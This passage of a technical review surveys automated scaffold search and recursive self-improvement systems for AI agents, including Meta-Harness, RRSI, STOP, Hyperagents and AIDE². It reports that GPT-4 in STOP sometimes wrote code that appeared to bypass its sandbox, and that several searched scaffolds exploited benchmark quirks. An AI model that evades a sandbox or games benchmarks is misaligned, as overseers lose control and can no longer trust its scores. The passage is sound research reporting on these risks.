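*O* is the part of the gain that comes from overfitting to peculiarities of the benchmark. *T* is the part that extra test-time compute would have produced anyway, and *G* is the remainder. If you add the three lines, the terms for the two comparison scaffolds cancel, leaving the whole gain, *S*(*Ĥ*) − *S*(*H*₀).

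In one of the searches, Claude Opus 4.8 used Meta-Harness to redesign a scaffold for the small model Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench Verified. The score rose by 27.1 points, or 13 of the 48 search tasks. The new scaffold warned the model that its fix was too large once it added 12 lines or deleted 8, because successful fixes in the search had mostly been short. Switching off this warning removed 23 per cent of the gain, which is three tasks. The scaffold also called the model 1.44 times as often. When the original scaffold got three attempts at each task instead of two, it solved three more, another 23 per cent. That leaves seven tasks, or 54 per cent:

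$$27.1 \approx 6.25 + 6.25 + 14.6$$

Part of this remainder came from a message that tells the model when its last command failed to change any file. Such a message would be useful in any code repository.

Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis for 25 combinations of working model, benchmark and search method. The search methods were Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which edits only a written skill. In 21 of the 25 combinations, the gain was too large to be chance. On average, overfitting accounted for 54 per cent of these gains and extra compute for 14 per cent. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 combinations.

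The results differ very widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. LiveMath consists of multiple-choice questions in research-level mathematics. CREATE requires many varied answers to a question, and the score rises with the number of good ones.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting (%) | Extra compute (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
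| ALFWorld | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |
| All | 21 | 54 | 14 | 32 |

Thirteen of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, so another choice of benchmarks would have given a very different overall figure.

The most extreme case is an ALFWorld scaffold for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It raised success on the search tasks from 0 to 100 per cent without calling the model. The designer wrote a 503-line program with a table of the likely places for 47 kinds of object and a fixed sequence of steps for each chore, such as taking something to the fridge to cool it. The ALFWorld scaffold in Life-Harness also did much of the work itself, but it did not replace the model altogether.

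A designer can memorise what works in ALFWorld because a few rules generate all the games. Bugs in real software have much less in common, so there is less to memorise, and almost none of the gain on SWE-bench Verified comes from memorisation.

But the remainder is only an upper bound on real improvement. The analysis agent can remove only the shortcuts that it recognises and can separate from the rest of the code. Any shortcut it misses stays in *G*, and so can some of the luck that helped one scaffold win the search. Two of the SWE-bench gains, of 8.3 and 12.5 points, were entirely remainder, yet both scaffolds did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

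### Shortcuts that survive a held-out test

Held-out tasks are the standard protection against overfitting, but they don't help when they share the quirks of the tasks used in the search. The ALFWorld program that never called the model solved 93.3 per cent of the held-out games, even though Ding and colleagues had kept some chores and a room out of the search. ALFWorld is a well-known benchmark, and the designer model may have learned its rules in training.

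LiveMath has a simpler flaw. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one choice is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and that choice was always right. All three search methods found this pattern and produced scaffolds that either instruct the model to prefer that choice or select it without calling the model. The same choice appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions, where it is also always right. With its new scaffold, the 0.8-billion-parameter model got all 53 right but only 31 per cent of the others.

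Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the gain on the search tasks in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in 8. Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the final scaffold by its score on a separate validation set. With Meta-Harness, this raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same flaw. It lowered the held-out score in 6 of 16 cases.

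### More reliable, or able to do more

A scaffold can raise pass@1 without helping the agent solve anything new, meaning a task on which its success rate was zero. Suppose an agent solves a task in 5 per cent of its attempts. Its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts (pass@*k*) is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 96 per cent for 64 attempts. If a better scaffold raises the success rate to 50 per cent, pass@1 on this task rises by 45 points but pass@64 rises by less than 4.

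*Elicitation or Expansion?* uses this difference to examine scaffolds that Claude Opus 5 designed with Meta-Harness. On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case, GPT-OSS-20B solved 44.0 per cent of the tasks in one attempt with the new scaffold. GPT-OSS-120B, six times its size, solved 28.0 per cent with the original scaffold. This lead shrank with more attempts, and the larger model was ahead from the eleventh attempt on. After 64 attempts, the larger model had solved 60 per cent of the tasks at least once, compared with 56 per cent for the smaller model.

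The small model's pass@1 was 25 points higher than with its own original scaffold, but its pass@64 was only 3 points higher. It solved seven cases it had never solved before and no longer solved four that it had. About five-sixths of the improvement in pass@1 came from cases it could already solve sometimes.

This matters for a compounding loop because each round builds on earlier successes. A designer learns from traces of successful runs, and developers can train the next model on them. Anyone willing to pay for the attempts can get such a trace for a task the agent solves once in 64 tries, but not for one it never solves. Greater reliability reduces the number of attempts needed per success, but that saving is limited because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. New kinds of success give the next round material that the last one didn't have.

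The distinction is less sharp for long tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 necessary steps right 90 per cent of the time finishes the whole task in about 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes in about 82 per cent of attempts. Designing a scaffold is also a long task, so better reliability at small steps might eventually let an agent do harder design work. *Elicitation or Expansion?* measures success only on whole tasks, so it doesn't show how much this helps.

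Reach did grow on some interactive tasks. For one HotpotQA question, Qwen3-8B had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*, which took two searches. The original scaffold repeated the question as the second search, and the model never saw the relevant article in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the name the first search had found. The model then saw the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

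GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5 per cent of AppWorld's hard tasks at least once in 128 attempts with its original scaffold, and 88.9 and 92.1 per cent with the two new scaffolds. It also solved 92.1 per cent with the original scaffold and a higher reasoning setting, so a developer could have matched the better new scaffold on this measure without searching for one.

In a text-classification task, the model's information is mostly fixed in advance. An interactive scaffold can get the model information it would otherwise lack, which probably explains why reach grew here. The growth was limited on hard HotpotQA questions, where the share solved at least once rose from 70.7 per cent to at most 73.2. A second search that concentrated on hard questions made the agent more reliable at them but didn't increase the number it could solve.

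The text-classification scaffold also did worse than the original scaffold on new material, with a pass@64 6 to 11 points lower on three other datasets. One cause is in its code, which lets the model give several labels at once when a dataset has many short ones. That is right for criminal charges, but the scaffold also allowed it for customer messages to a bank, which each have exactly one correct label, and the model failed by giving two.

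A scaffold can also gain reach overall while losing tasks that the original solved. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examined sixteen scaffolds produced by four search methods from two starting scaffolds on two benchmarks, all with GPT-5.4. With eight attempts per task, each of the sixteen solved some tasks that its starting scaffold never did, and failed every attempt at some that its starting scaffold had solved. In one case, pass@1 rose by 5.2 points while the agent gained thirteen tasks and lost ten. Some of this turnover is chance, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43 per cent of the time. Pass@1 rose for eleven of the sixteen, but eight of those eleven cost more per attempt than the original, so extra compute may explain some of their gain.

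### Scaffold search against plain repetition

Some of the gain from a search comes from extra compute, so an alternative is to spend the same money on more attempts. *Agentic Harness Engineering* and similar papers had not compared the two at equal cost. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method started from a scaffold with only a command line and could make five attempts at every task.

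Plain repetition makes five independent attempts. In sequential refinement, the model sees a summary of its previous attempt before each new one. Scaffold evolution uses the attempts to improve one scaffold for all tasks, with the loop from *Agentic Harness Engineering*. The last method rewrites the scaffold separately for each task. The table gives the averages over the three models. In the middle column, the agent never sees the benchmark's tests and has to settle on one answer. In the right-hand column, it learns after each attempt whether the tests passed, and a task counts if any of the five attempts succeeded.

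| Method | Without tests (%) | With tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Plain repetition | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution, shared | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold evolution, per task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In both columns, a method that doesn't change the scaffold gets the best result. Without tests, the shared scaffold performed slightly worse than the original.

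This comparison is somewhat unfair to scaffold evolution, because repetition takes five attempts at every future task, whereas a better scaffold, once found, needs only one. The more important test is therefore whether the new scaffold does better on other tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 to choose the winner and kept 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2 per cent with both the original scaffold and the new one. With ten rounds instead of five, which they tried only with Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 63.0 per cent and the original 63.3.

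The designer's edits were sensible, but many stored facts about particular tasks, such as which version of a program to install. A competent agent can usually find such facts itself. Storing them saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, while the hardest tasks stayed unsolved.

Still, the search ran each task only once per round, whereas *Agentic Harness Engineering* got its best result after switching to two runs per task. Also, 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points. The result is good evidence against large general gains on this benchmark, but weak evidence against small ones.

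Results differed on long games, which leave more room for improvement and give constant feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, the agent could revise its scaffold while it played. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with a person. Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

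One of the games requires the player to match symbols. GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols when it could change only its notes, and it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions. Opus 4.8 wrote about eleven tools per game and used them about 130 times.

Agents in these games were limited to 2,000 actions, but thinking and running their own tools did not count, so the agents that rewrote their scaffolds may have used more compute. On EdgeBench, a set of longer computer games, each method had 12 hours, and the advantage was smaller. Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8.

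Each of these scaffolds fits a single game and would be little use in another. Only the model's ability to write suitable tools for unfamiliar tasks carries over. That ability is valuable, but the model had it from the start, and it still has to write new tools for each new game.

### Restraining the search

The usual remedy for overfitting in statistics is regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its data. *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to scaffold search. It lets the designer edit any part of the scaffold but restricts how the designer proposes changes and which changes are kept.

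In the first rounds, a proposal may combine three or four edits. The limit falls gradually to one, so in later rounds it is clear which edit caused a change in the score. The designer gets a record of everything it has tried. If progress stalls, it has to use one of its proposals to change a part of the scaffold it hasn't touched yet.

Before a new scaffold is tested, a second model reads its code and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or anything else specific to the benchmark. A rejected shortcut therefore never gets a high score that would lead the loop to keep it. The loop also reruns the unchanged scaffold at the start to measure how much its score varies by chance, and rejects any new scaffold that scores below the best so far by more than that amount.

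Extra compute has to pay for itself. Let Δ*S* be the gain in score and Δ*C* the relative increase in tokens. When the gain exceeds chance variation, the new scaffold must satisfy

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S$$

On Terminal-Bench, the two constants allow 10 per cent more tokens, plus 25 per cent for each additional successful attempt. A scaffold with seven more successes could use up to 185 per cent more tokens (10 + 7 × 25). A scaffold with one extra success, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, could use only 35 per cent more. If edits to one part of the scaffold haven't raised the score for several rounds, the loop sends the designer a suggestion to delete them.

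In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 designed scaffolds for itself on a set of legal tasks. Xia and colleagues tested these scaffolds on three other benchmarks of professional work, which the search had not used. They also repeated the search with some or all of the restraints removed.

| Scaffold | Search tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
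| Search without restraints | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Only proposals restrained | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Only selection restrained | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestrained search did best on the tasks used during the search and worst on unfamiliar ones. RRSI gained 1.1 points on the search tasks and 3.5 to 4.7 points on each of the other three benchmarks. On those three, Meta-Harness, which started from the same scaffold, gained about one point on average, and Agentic Harness Engineering lost half a point.

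Models graded the work on those three benchmarks, so a scaffold could in principle have learned to write in a style that such graders score highly. But RRSI also gained 4.3 points on an unfamiliar set of engineering problems graded by simulators, and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified after a search on Terminal-Bench.

This is the best evidence so far that a scaffold search can produce general improvements. But some of the gain may come from extra compute, since RRSI's scaffold uses 55 per cent more tokens than the original and the comparison doesn't let the original use as many. The unfamiliar tasks also don't include scaffold design, and the loop would compound only if the gains carried over to it.

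A different team has since tested RRSI on stronger starting agents. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several searches on 100 programming tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in mini-SWE-agent. The team tested the results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks from other repositories, where the original scaffold scored 73.2 per cent. The scaffold found by Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the search tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. With RRSI, no proposal passed the acceptance rule, so someone using it as intended would have kept the original scaffold and gained nothing. The team tested the best rejected proposal anyway, and it gained 0.3 points.

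The team's own method, TransHarness, compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and adds advice that appears only in certain situations. The advice describes what to check against the task's requirements and leaves the correction to the agent. TransHarness raised the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.4 to 8.8, so this result alone could be chance. But scores rose by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all twelve combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark that the team tried, which would be unlikely if the method did nothing.

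TransHarness did better than Meta-Harness almost entirely because it broke less. Both recovered about 13 points' worth of failed attempts on DeepSWE, but Meta-Harness turned 16.8 points' worth of successes into failures, and TransHarness only 9.7. Let *p* be the original success rate, *r* the share of failures that a new scaffold recovers, and *q* the share of successes that it breaks. The change in the score is

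$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q$$

which is positive only if *q*/*r* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. An agent that solves half its tasks improves whenever *r* is larger than *q*. For an agent that solves 90 per cent, *r* has to be more than nine times *q*. As a loop raises the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, its edits therefore have to become steadily safer, or it has to move on to harder tasks, where there are more failures to recover.

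## Systems that rewrite their own improvement process

The fifth premise is that the improver also improves. In Meta-Harness, the designer works in the same scaffold in every round, so it gets no better at designing, however much its designs help other agents. Several newer systems remove this restriction, some by letting a model edit the code that does the editing and others by training the model on the results.

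A fair test of whether a system has become a better designer of agents is to give the old and new versions of the designer the same starting agent, the same unfamiliar tasks and the same budget, and compare how much each improves the agent. A rising score alone can't show this, and neither can a comparison of early and late rounds. Late rounds start from an agent whose easy faults have already been fixed, so a better designer may still add less.

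Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, express the result as a single number. Let *A* be the starting agent, *M* an improver, and *k* the number of new agents that *M* may produce from *A* and its descendants. If *A*ₖ is the new agent with the highest validation score, and *S* is the score on held-out tasks, then

$$\text{imp@}k(M) = S(A_k) - S(A)$$

The improver has improved if this number is higher for the new *M* than for the old one, with everything else unchanged. A loop would accelerate only if the number kept rising with each version of the improver, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

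### An improver applied to its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind with GPT-4 in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They started with a short program, called the improver, that takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver can take any code as input, including its own.

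To improve itself, it needs a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average result that an improver achieves on a set of sample problems. If *û* is this score, *L* the language model and *I*ₜ the improver after *t* rounds, then

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\; I_{t-1},\; L)$$

The old improver appears twice on the right because it is both the tool and the thing the tool works on.

The sample problems involved predicting the labels of strings of bits. A hidden rule determines the labels, but some of them are wrong. Over five runs, the average score on new problems of this type rose during the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, with the original on five other types of problem. The table gives the scores as percentages.

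| Problem | Starting solution | Original improver | Evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying random logical formulas | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Dividing a network in two to cut the most links | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Bit strings with no wrong labels | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

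The evolved improver passes the test on these problems. GPT-4 found better ways to search, such as keeping several good solutions at once and alternating between refining them and trying something new. But these are small programs, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on such problems isn't necessarily better at improving itself. They also didn't think the resulting scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand.

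With GPT-3.5, average performance fell over successive rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3 per cent or more. Some of the model's ideas, such as replacing random pieces of text in the code, left a solution to the sample problem intact but damaged the improver. In other runs, the loop selected an improver that returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped.

The experiment also showed why something outside the loop has to enforce an equal budget. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, improvers that ignored the limits scored higher, so the loop favoured those improvers. In 42 of 10,000 separate attempts to improve the original improver, GPT-4 wrote code that appeared to bypass the sandbox, usually with a comment about efficiency.

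### An archive of agents

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad edit can spoil every later round. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive instead. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests.

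In each iteration, the system picks one or more coding agents from the archive. Each agent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which the system tests on programming tasks. It adds the successful new agents to the archive and discards the rest. Since the system can return to older agents, one unproductive line of edits doesn't end the search. After 80 iterations, the score on Polyglot, a benchmark of requested changes to code repositories, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

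This is arguably recursive because editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should get better at editing itself. The argument doesn't extend to other kinds of work, since an agent that learns to write better poetry, to use Zhang and colleagues' example, won't necessarily edit its own code better. Even a coding agent can get better at coding tasks without getting better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

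Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot edit the procedure, written by its developers, that determines from the test results what the next edit should address. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one Python program with two components: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The system still keeps an archive and picks parents at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working descendants. In the main experiments, hyperagents cannot edit the tests or the rule for picking parents.

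On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two systems differed more outside coding, where Zhang and colleagues ran each system for 100 iterations on two tasks at once. The tasks were predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions, which score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. The table gives median held-out scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

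| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Keeping the original meta agent or removing the archive eliminated most of the gain. However, hyperagents did not significantly outperform the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers had adapted by hand. The editable improver seems to have replaced some human engineering here, without clearly doing better.

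The gain on paper review is also exaggerated, because the starting agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. The underlying model may already have been able to judge papers.

### Carrying the improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues then applied their test for improvers. They took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots and had it build an agent to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task the hyperagents had never seen. Each hyperagent could make 50 new agents but could not change itself during the test.

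| What they carried over | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The evolved meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit, so the improver had become better at improving, not only at reviewing papers or writing rewards. It had added code to record each generation's scores and show the trend, and had started to keep notes. In one note from the paper-review task, it wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and a later version should combine the two. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of zero on the same task.

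This is a real gain in the ability to improve, but the size of the gap is misleading. The starting grader scored zero, again because of its output format, and in most runs the original improver failed to fix this in 50 attempts. The measure also holds the number of attempts equal, but not the compute used in each.

In a longer experiment, the head start made no statistically significant difference. After 200 iterations with self-editing allowed, runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610. The evolved improvers had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations without editing themselves, so four times as many iterations, with self-editing, added only 0.010.

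Either the improvers had stopped getting better, or the task left them little to gain. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the second problem in general terms: an agent's improvement slows or stalls once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The grading task still left some room for improvement, since a run that started from a researcher-built grader raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

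### Frontier models that edit the scaffold they run in

The starting agents in those experiments were weak. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) asked whether a current frontier model can start with almost nothing and build itself a scaffold as good as a commercial one. The scaffold began as a 49-line file with a short prompt, a command line and a loop.

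In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. The same model then read the full records and edited the scaffold it was running in. Self-Harness had also let a model propose edits from inside its current scaffold, but it kept only edits that passed a score comparison. Xu's loop accepted any new version that ran and stayed within a line limit, which allowed 500 added lines in the first round and fell to 100 in the last. The table shows average success rates on held-out tasks. The commercial scaffold was Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

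| Model | Original 49 lines | After five rounds | Commercial scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

Three of the four models matched the work of professional engineers in five rounds, although GLM-5.3-Flash's gain over the original scaffold was small enough to be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it in three separate runs. On five benchmarks that the search hadn't used, its scaffold averaged 12.5 points above the original, but nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The original scaffold passed every command's full output to the model, and a single broad search could print tens of millions of characters and end the run. The new scaffold truncates long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6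 points, which could be chance.

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from attempts that had previously crashed or run out of time. All four models had shortened long outputs and trimmed old conversation by the end of the first round, and had limited how long commands could run by the end of the second. These are the repairs any engineer would make first. GLM-5.3 did more than make these repairs, since over half of its gain came from tasks it had previously finished with a wrong answer.

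Such a loop can go wrong, as it did with GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first round, Luna made the scaffold delete older messages when a conversation grew too long. Some of the deleted messages contained information the agent still needed, including the user's requests, so the agent kept searching and its runs became longer. Luna treated the extra searching as useless repetition and cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. The share of its attempts that timed out rose from 6 per cent at the start to 31 per cent by the end.

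Xu then ran two more rounds with GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval. Their Claw-Eval scores rose by 2.5 and 2.8 points, mainly because they improved how the scaffold handles images. But Sol's average on the first five benchmarks fell by 2.7 points, partly because a new rule made one category of tasks impossible to complete.

The designer works inside the scaffold it has just edited, so these runs have the form of a recursive loop. They don't show that the designer improved, because Xu didn't compare edits made from inside the original scaffold with edits made from inside the evolved one. The main results also compare only the first version with the fifth, so they don't show whether the gains grew or shrank from round to round.

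### An evolved research agent as the improver

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system the company Weco used to make the missing comparison. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for AI research tasks, such as training a model to a higher score, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises the research agent's average score on data the agent can't see. The inner loop runs on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer loop on Claude Opus 4.7.

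In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which took two years to engineer, scored 0.749. The final research agent matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks outside the search, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the search tasks.

Many of the changes concern how the agent allocates its budget. The original agent always refined its highest-scoring solution and included the whole history in its prompts. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, such as rewriting aggressively or combining several solutions, and its prompts are typically 7 to 50 times shorter. It also writes fewer programs that score well for the wrong reason. In a test on GPU code, the share of cases in which a measured speed-up failed to carry over properly to real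 training fell from 55 to 32 per cent.

Accepted rewrites became rarer. The first two came within six proposals, and the other five took another 79. One would expect this from an improver that doesn't change, and in this run Weco's production agent drove the outer loop throughout. The agents it produced served only as material for the next rewrite. Weco calls the run recursive self-improvement, but by the definition used here it was repeated optimisation.

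To test for recursion, Weco put the research agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Both started from the same research agent and had 50 steps, and each completed three runs. The evolved agent ended with an average grade of 0.780 and the production agent with 0.782.

The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. Speed may be more informative than the final grades, which were both near the original run's 0.778 and may have been approaching the limit of these tasks. But three runs of each agent are too few to rule out luck, and more would have cost too much. Weco considers the result inconclusive. The test does suggest that a model can write an improver roughly as good as one that took engineers two years to build.

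### Feeding scaffold gains into the model

All of these systems leave the model's weights unchanged, which limits how good the improver can get. But a better scaffold also produces better execution traces, which developers can use to train the model. If the trained model then designs the next scaffold, improvements to the scaffold and the model can reinforce each other.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., May 2026) combines the two kinds of change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the traces of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, and decides whether to edit that model's scaffold or train its weights. If it chooses training, it also selects the training method. The system can alternate freely between the two, but in the three reported experiments it edited the scaffold until progress stalled and then switched to training. The table gives the scores at the start, after the scaffold edits, and after training.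 Higher is better on all three tasks.

| Task | Start | Scaffold edits | Scaffold edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming criminal charges (LawBench, % correct) | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| Speed of a program for graphics processors | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-expression data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training added far more than the scaffold edits had on the second task, where the program became twelve times as fast, but less on two others. On the gene data, the scaffold edits only tuned the settings of an existing method. After the first training step, the model also rounded the results to whole, non-negative numbers, as molecule counts must be. No earlier version had included this step, which takes two lines of code.

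The LawBench figure is probably too high, because the paper describes running the training attempts against the test cases themselves. There was also no comparison with training alone. Hebbar and colleagues warn that editing and training both optimise the same automatic score, so each can exploit weaknesses the other has introduced. SIA improves the agent but not the improver, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changes.

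In *Harness-Zero* (September 2026), Ye, Lu and colleagues moved the behaviour of a scaffold into a model's weights. Kimi K3 first designed specialised scaffolds for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked each of the small model's responses against the rules of the specialised scaffold before anything ran, and replaced faulty responses with ones the small model could have given using only a command line. Ye and colleagues trained the small model on the corrected runs and removed both the specialised scaffold and GPT-5.6 Sol.

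| Set-up | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, command line only | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, specialised scaffold | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Trained, command line only | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |

On average, the trained models did slightly better without the scaffolds than the original model did with them, and used far fewer tokens. Chemistry was the exception. Its scaffold included software for checking molecules and knowledge about reactions, which are harder to learn from examples than a habit such as inspecting a file before editing it. These figures come from a separate model for each field. A single model trained on all three averaged 35.8 per cent.

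Copying a stronger model is not enough to get this result. In the chemistry experiment, training the small model on GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions left it at 12 per cent. Training it on solutions that Sol produced inside the specialised scaffold lowered it to 3 per cent, because the small model kept trying to use tools it no longer had.

Harness-Zero offers a way to keep the gains from a scaffold when the scaffold becomes obsolete. A later search could then start from the stronger model. Ye and colleagues suggest repeating the process but ran it only once, with larger models as designer and reviewer, so they have no second gain to compare with the first.

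### Two cycles with a single model

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Meta-Harness, completed two full cycles with MASS, a system released in October. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the tasks, designs the workflows and judges the results. A workflow is a written plan that divides a task among copies of the model and specifies what each copy does, in what order, and what it has to report back.

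Lee and colleagues have a model propose a workflow for each of several research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, carry it out, and judge whether the result is better than the best so far. The model then repeats each task 18 times with the best workflow and ranks the results. The researchers train it on the highest-ranked runs, after removing the workflow from the prompt, so that it learns to organise the work without instructions. The trained model then proposes, runs and judges workflows in the next cycle. Before training, the model delegated work to another copy of itself in 1 of 110 runs. It did so in 48 after one cycle and in 87 after two.

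GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the work of successive versions on three test tasks. They preferred the first trained version to the original in 53.9 per cent of their judgements, and the second to the first in 60.8 per cent. The second gain was larger than the first, as a compounding loop would produce. But three tasks are very few, and the public benchmarks don't show the same pattern. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from published research, the score rose from 28.8 to 30.4 and then 31.7 per cent, but both increases were within the noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it fell slightly, from 37.3 to 35.2 per cent.

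Lee and colleagues also tested the improver separately. They had the original model carry out its own workflows and workflows designed by the first trained version. The judges preferred the results of the trained version's workflows 64 per cent of the time, although its training had included only runs in which the model did tasks, not runs in which it designed workflows. This is evidence that gains on ordinary tasks can carry over to designing workflows, but it falls short of the full test because the 12 tasks included the eight that had supplied the training data.

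The model also became a better judge, which helps the loop keep the right workflows. Its agreement with the two outside models rose from 73 to 91 per cent in the first cycle, but only to 93 per cent in the second. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the workflow swap with the second trained version, so it is unclear whether its design advantage kept growing.

They tested what a much stronger designer would add by making GPT-5.5 the designer and judge while the original Qwen model still did the tasks. Good workflows appeared substantially sooner than when Qwen filled every role. Using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less. But for 11 of the 12 tasks, Qwen alone found a workflow within 20 rounds that both outside models unanimously preferred to working without one. On these tasks, a stronger designer mainly reduced the number of rounds needed.

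## Testing as a limit on speed

The sixth premise is that rounds are short. A coding agent can write a new scaffold in minutes, but testing whether it is better requires running an agent on many long tasks. Lee and colleagues describe this testing as the main computational bottleneck of their search.

### What a search costs

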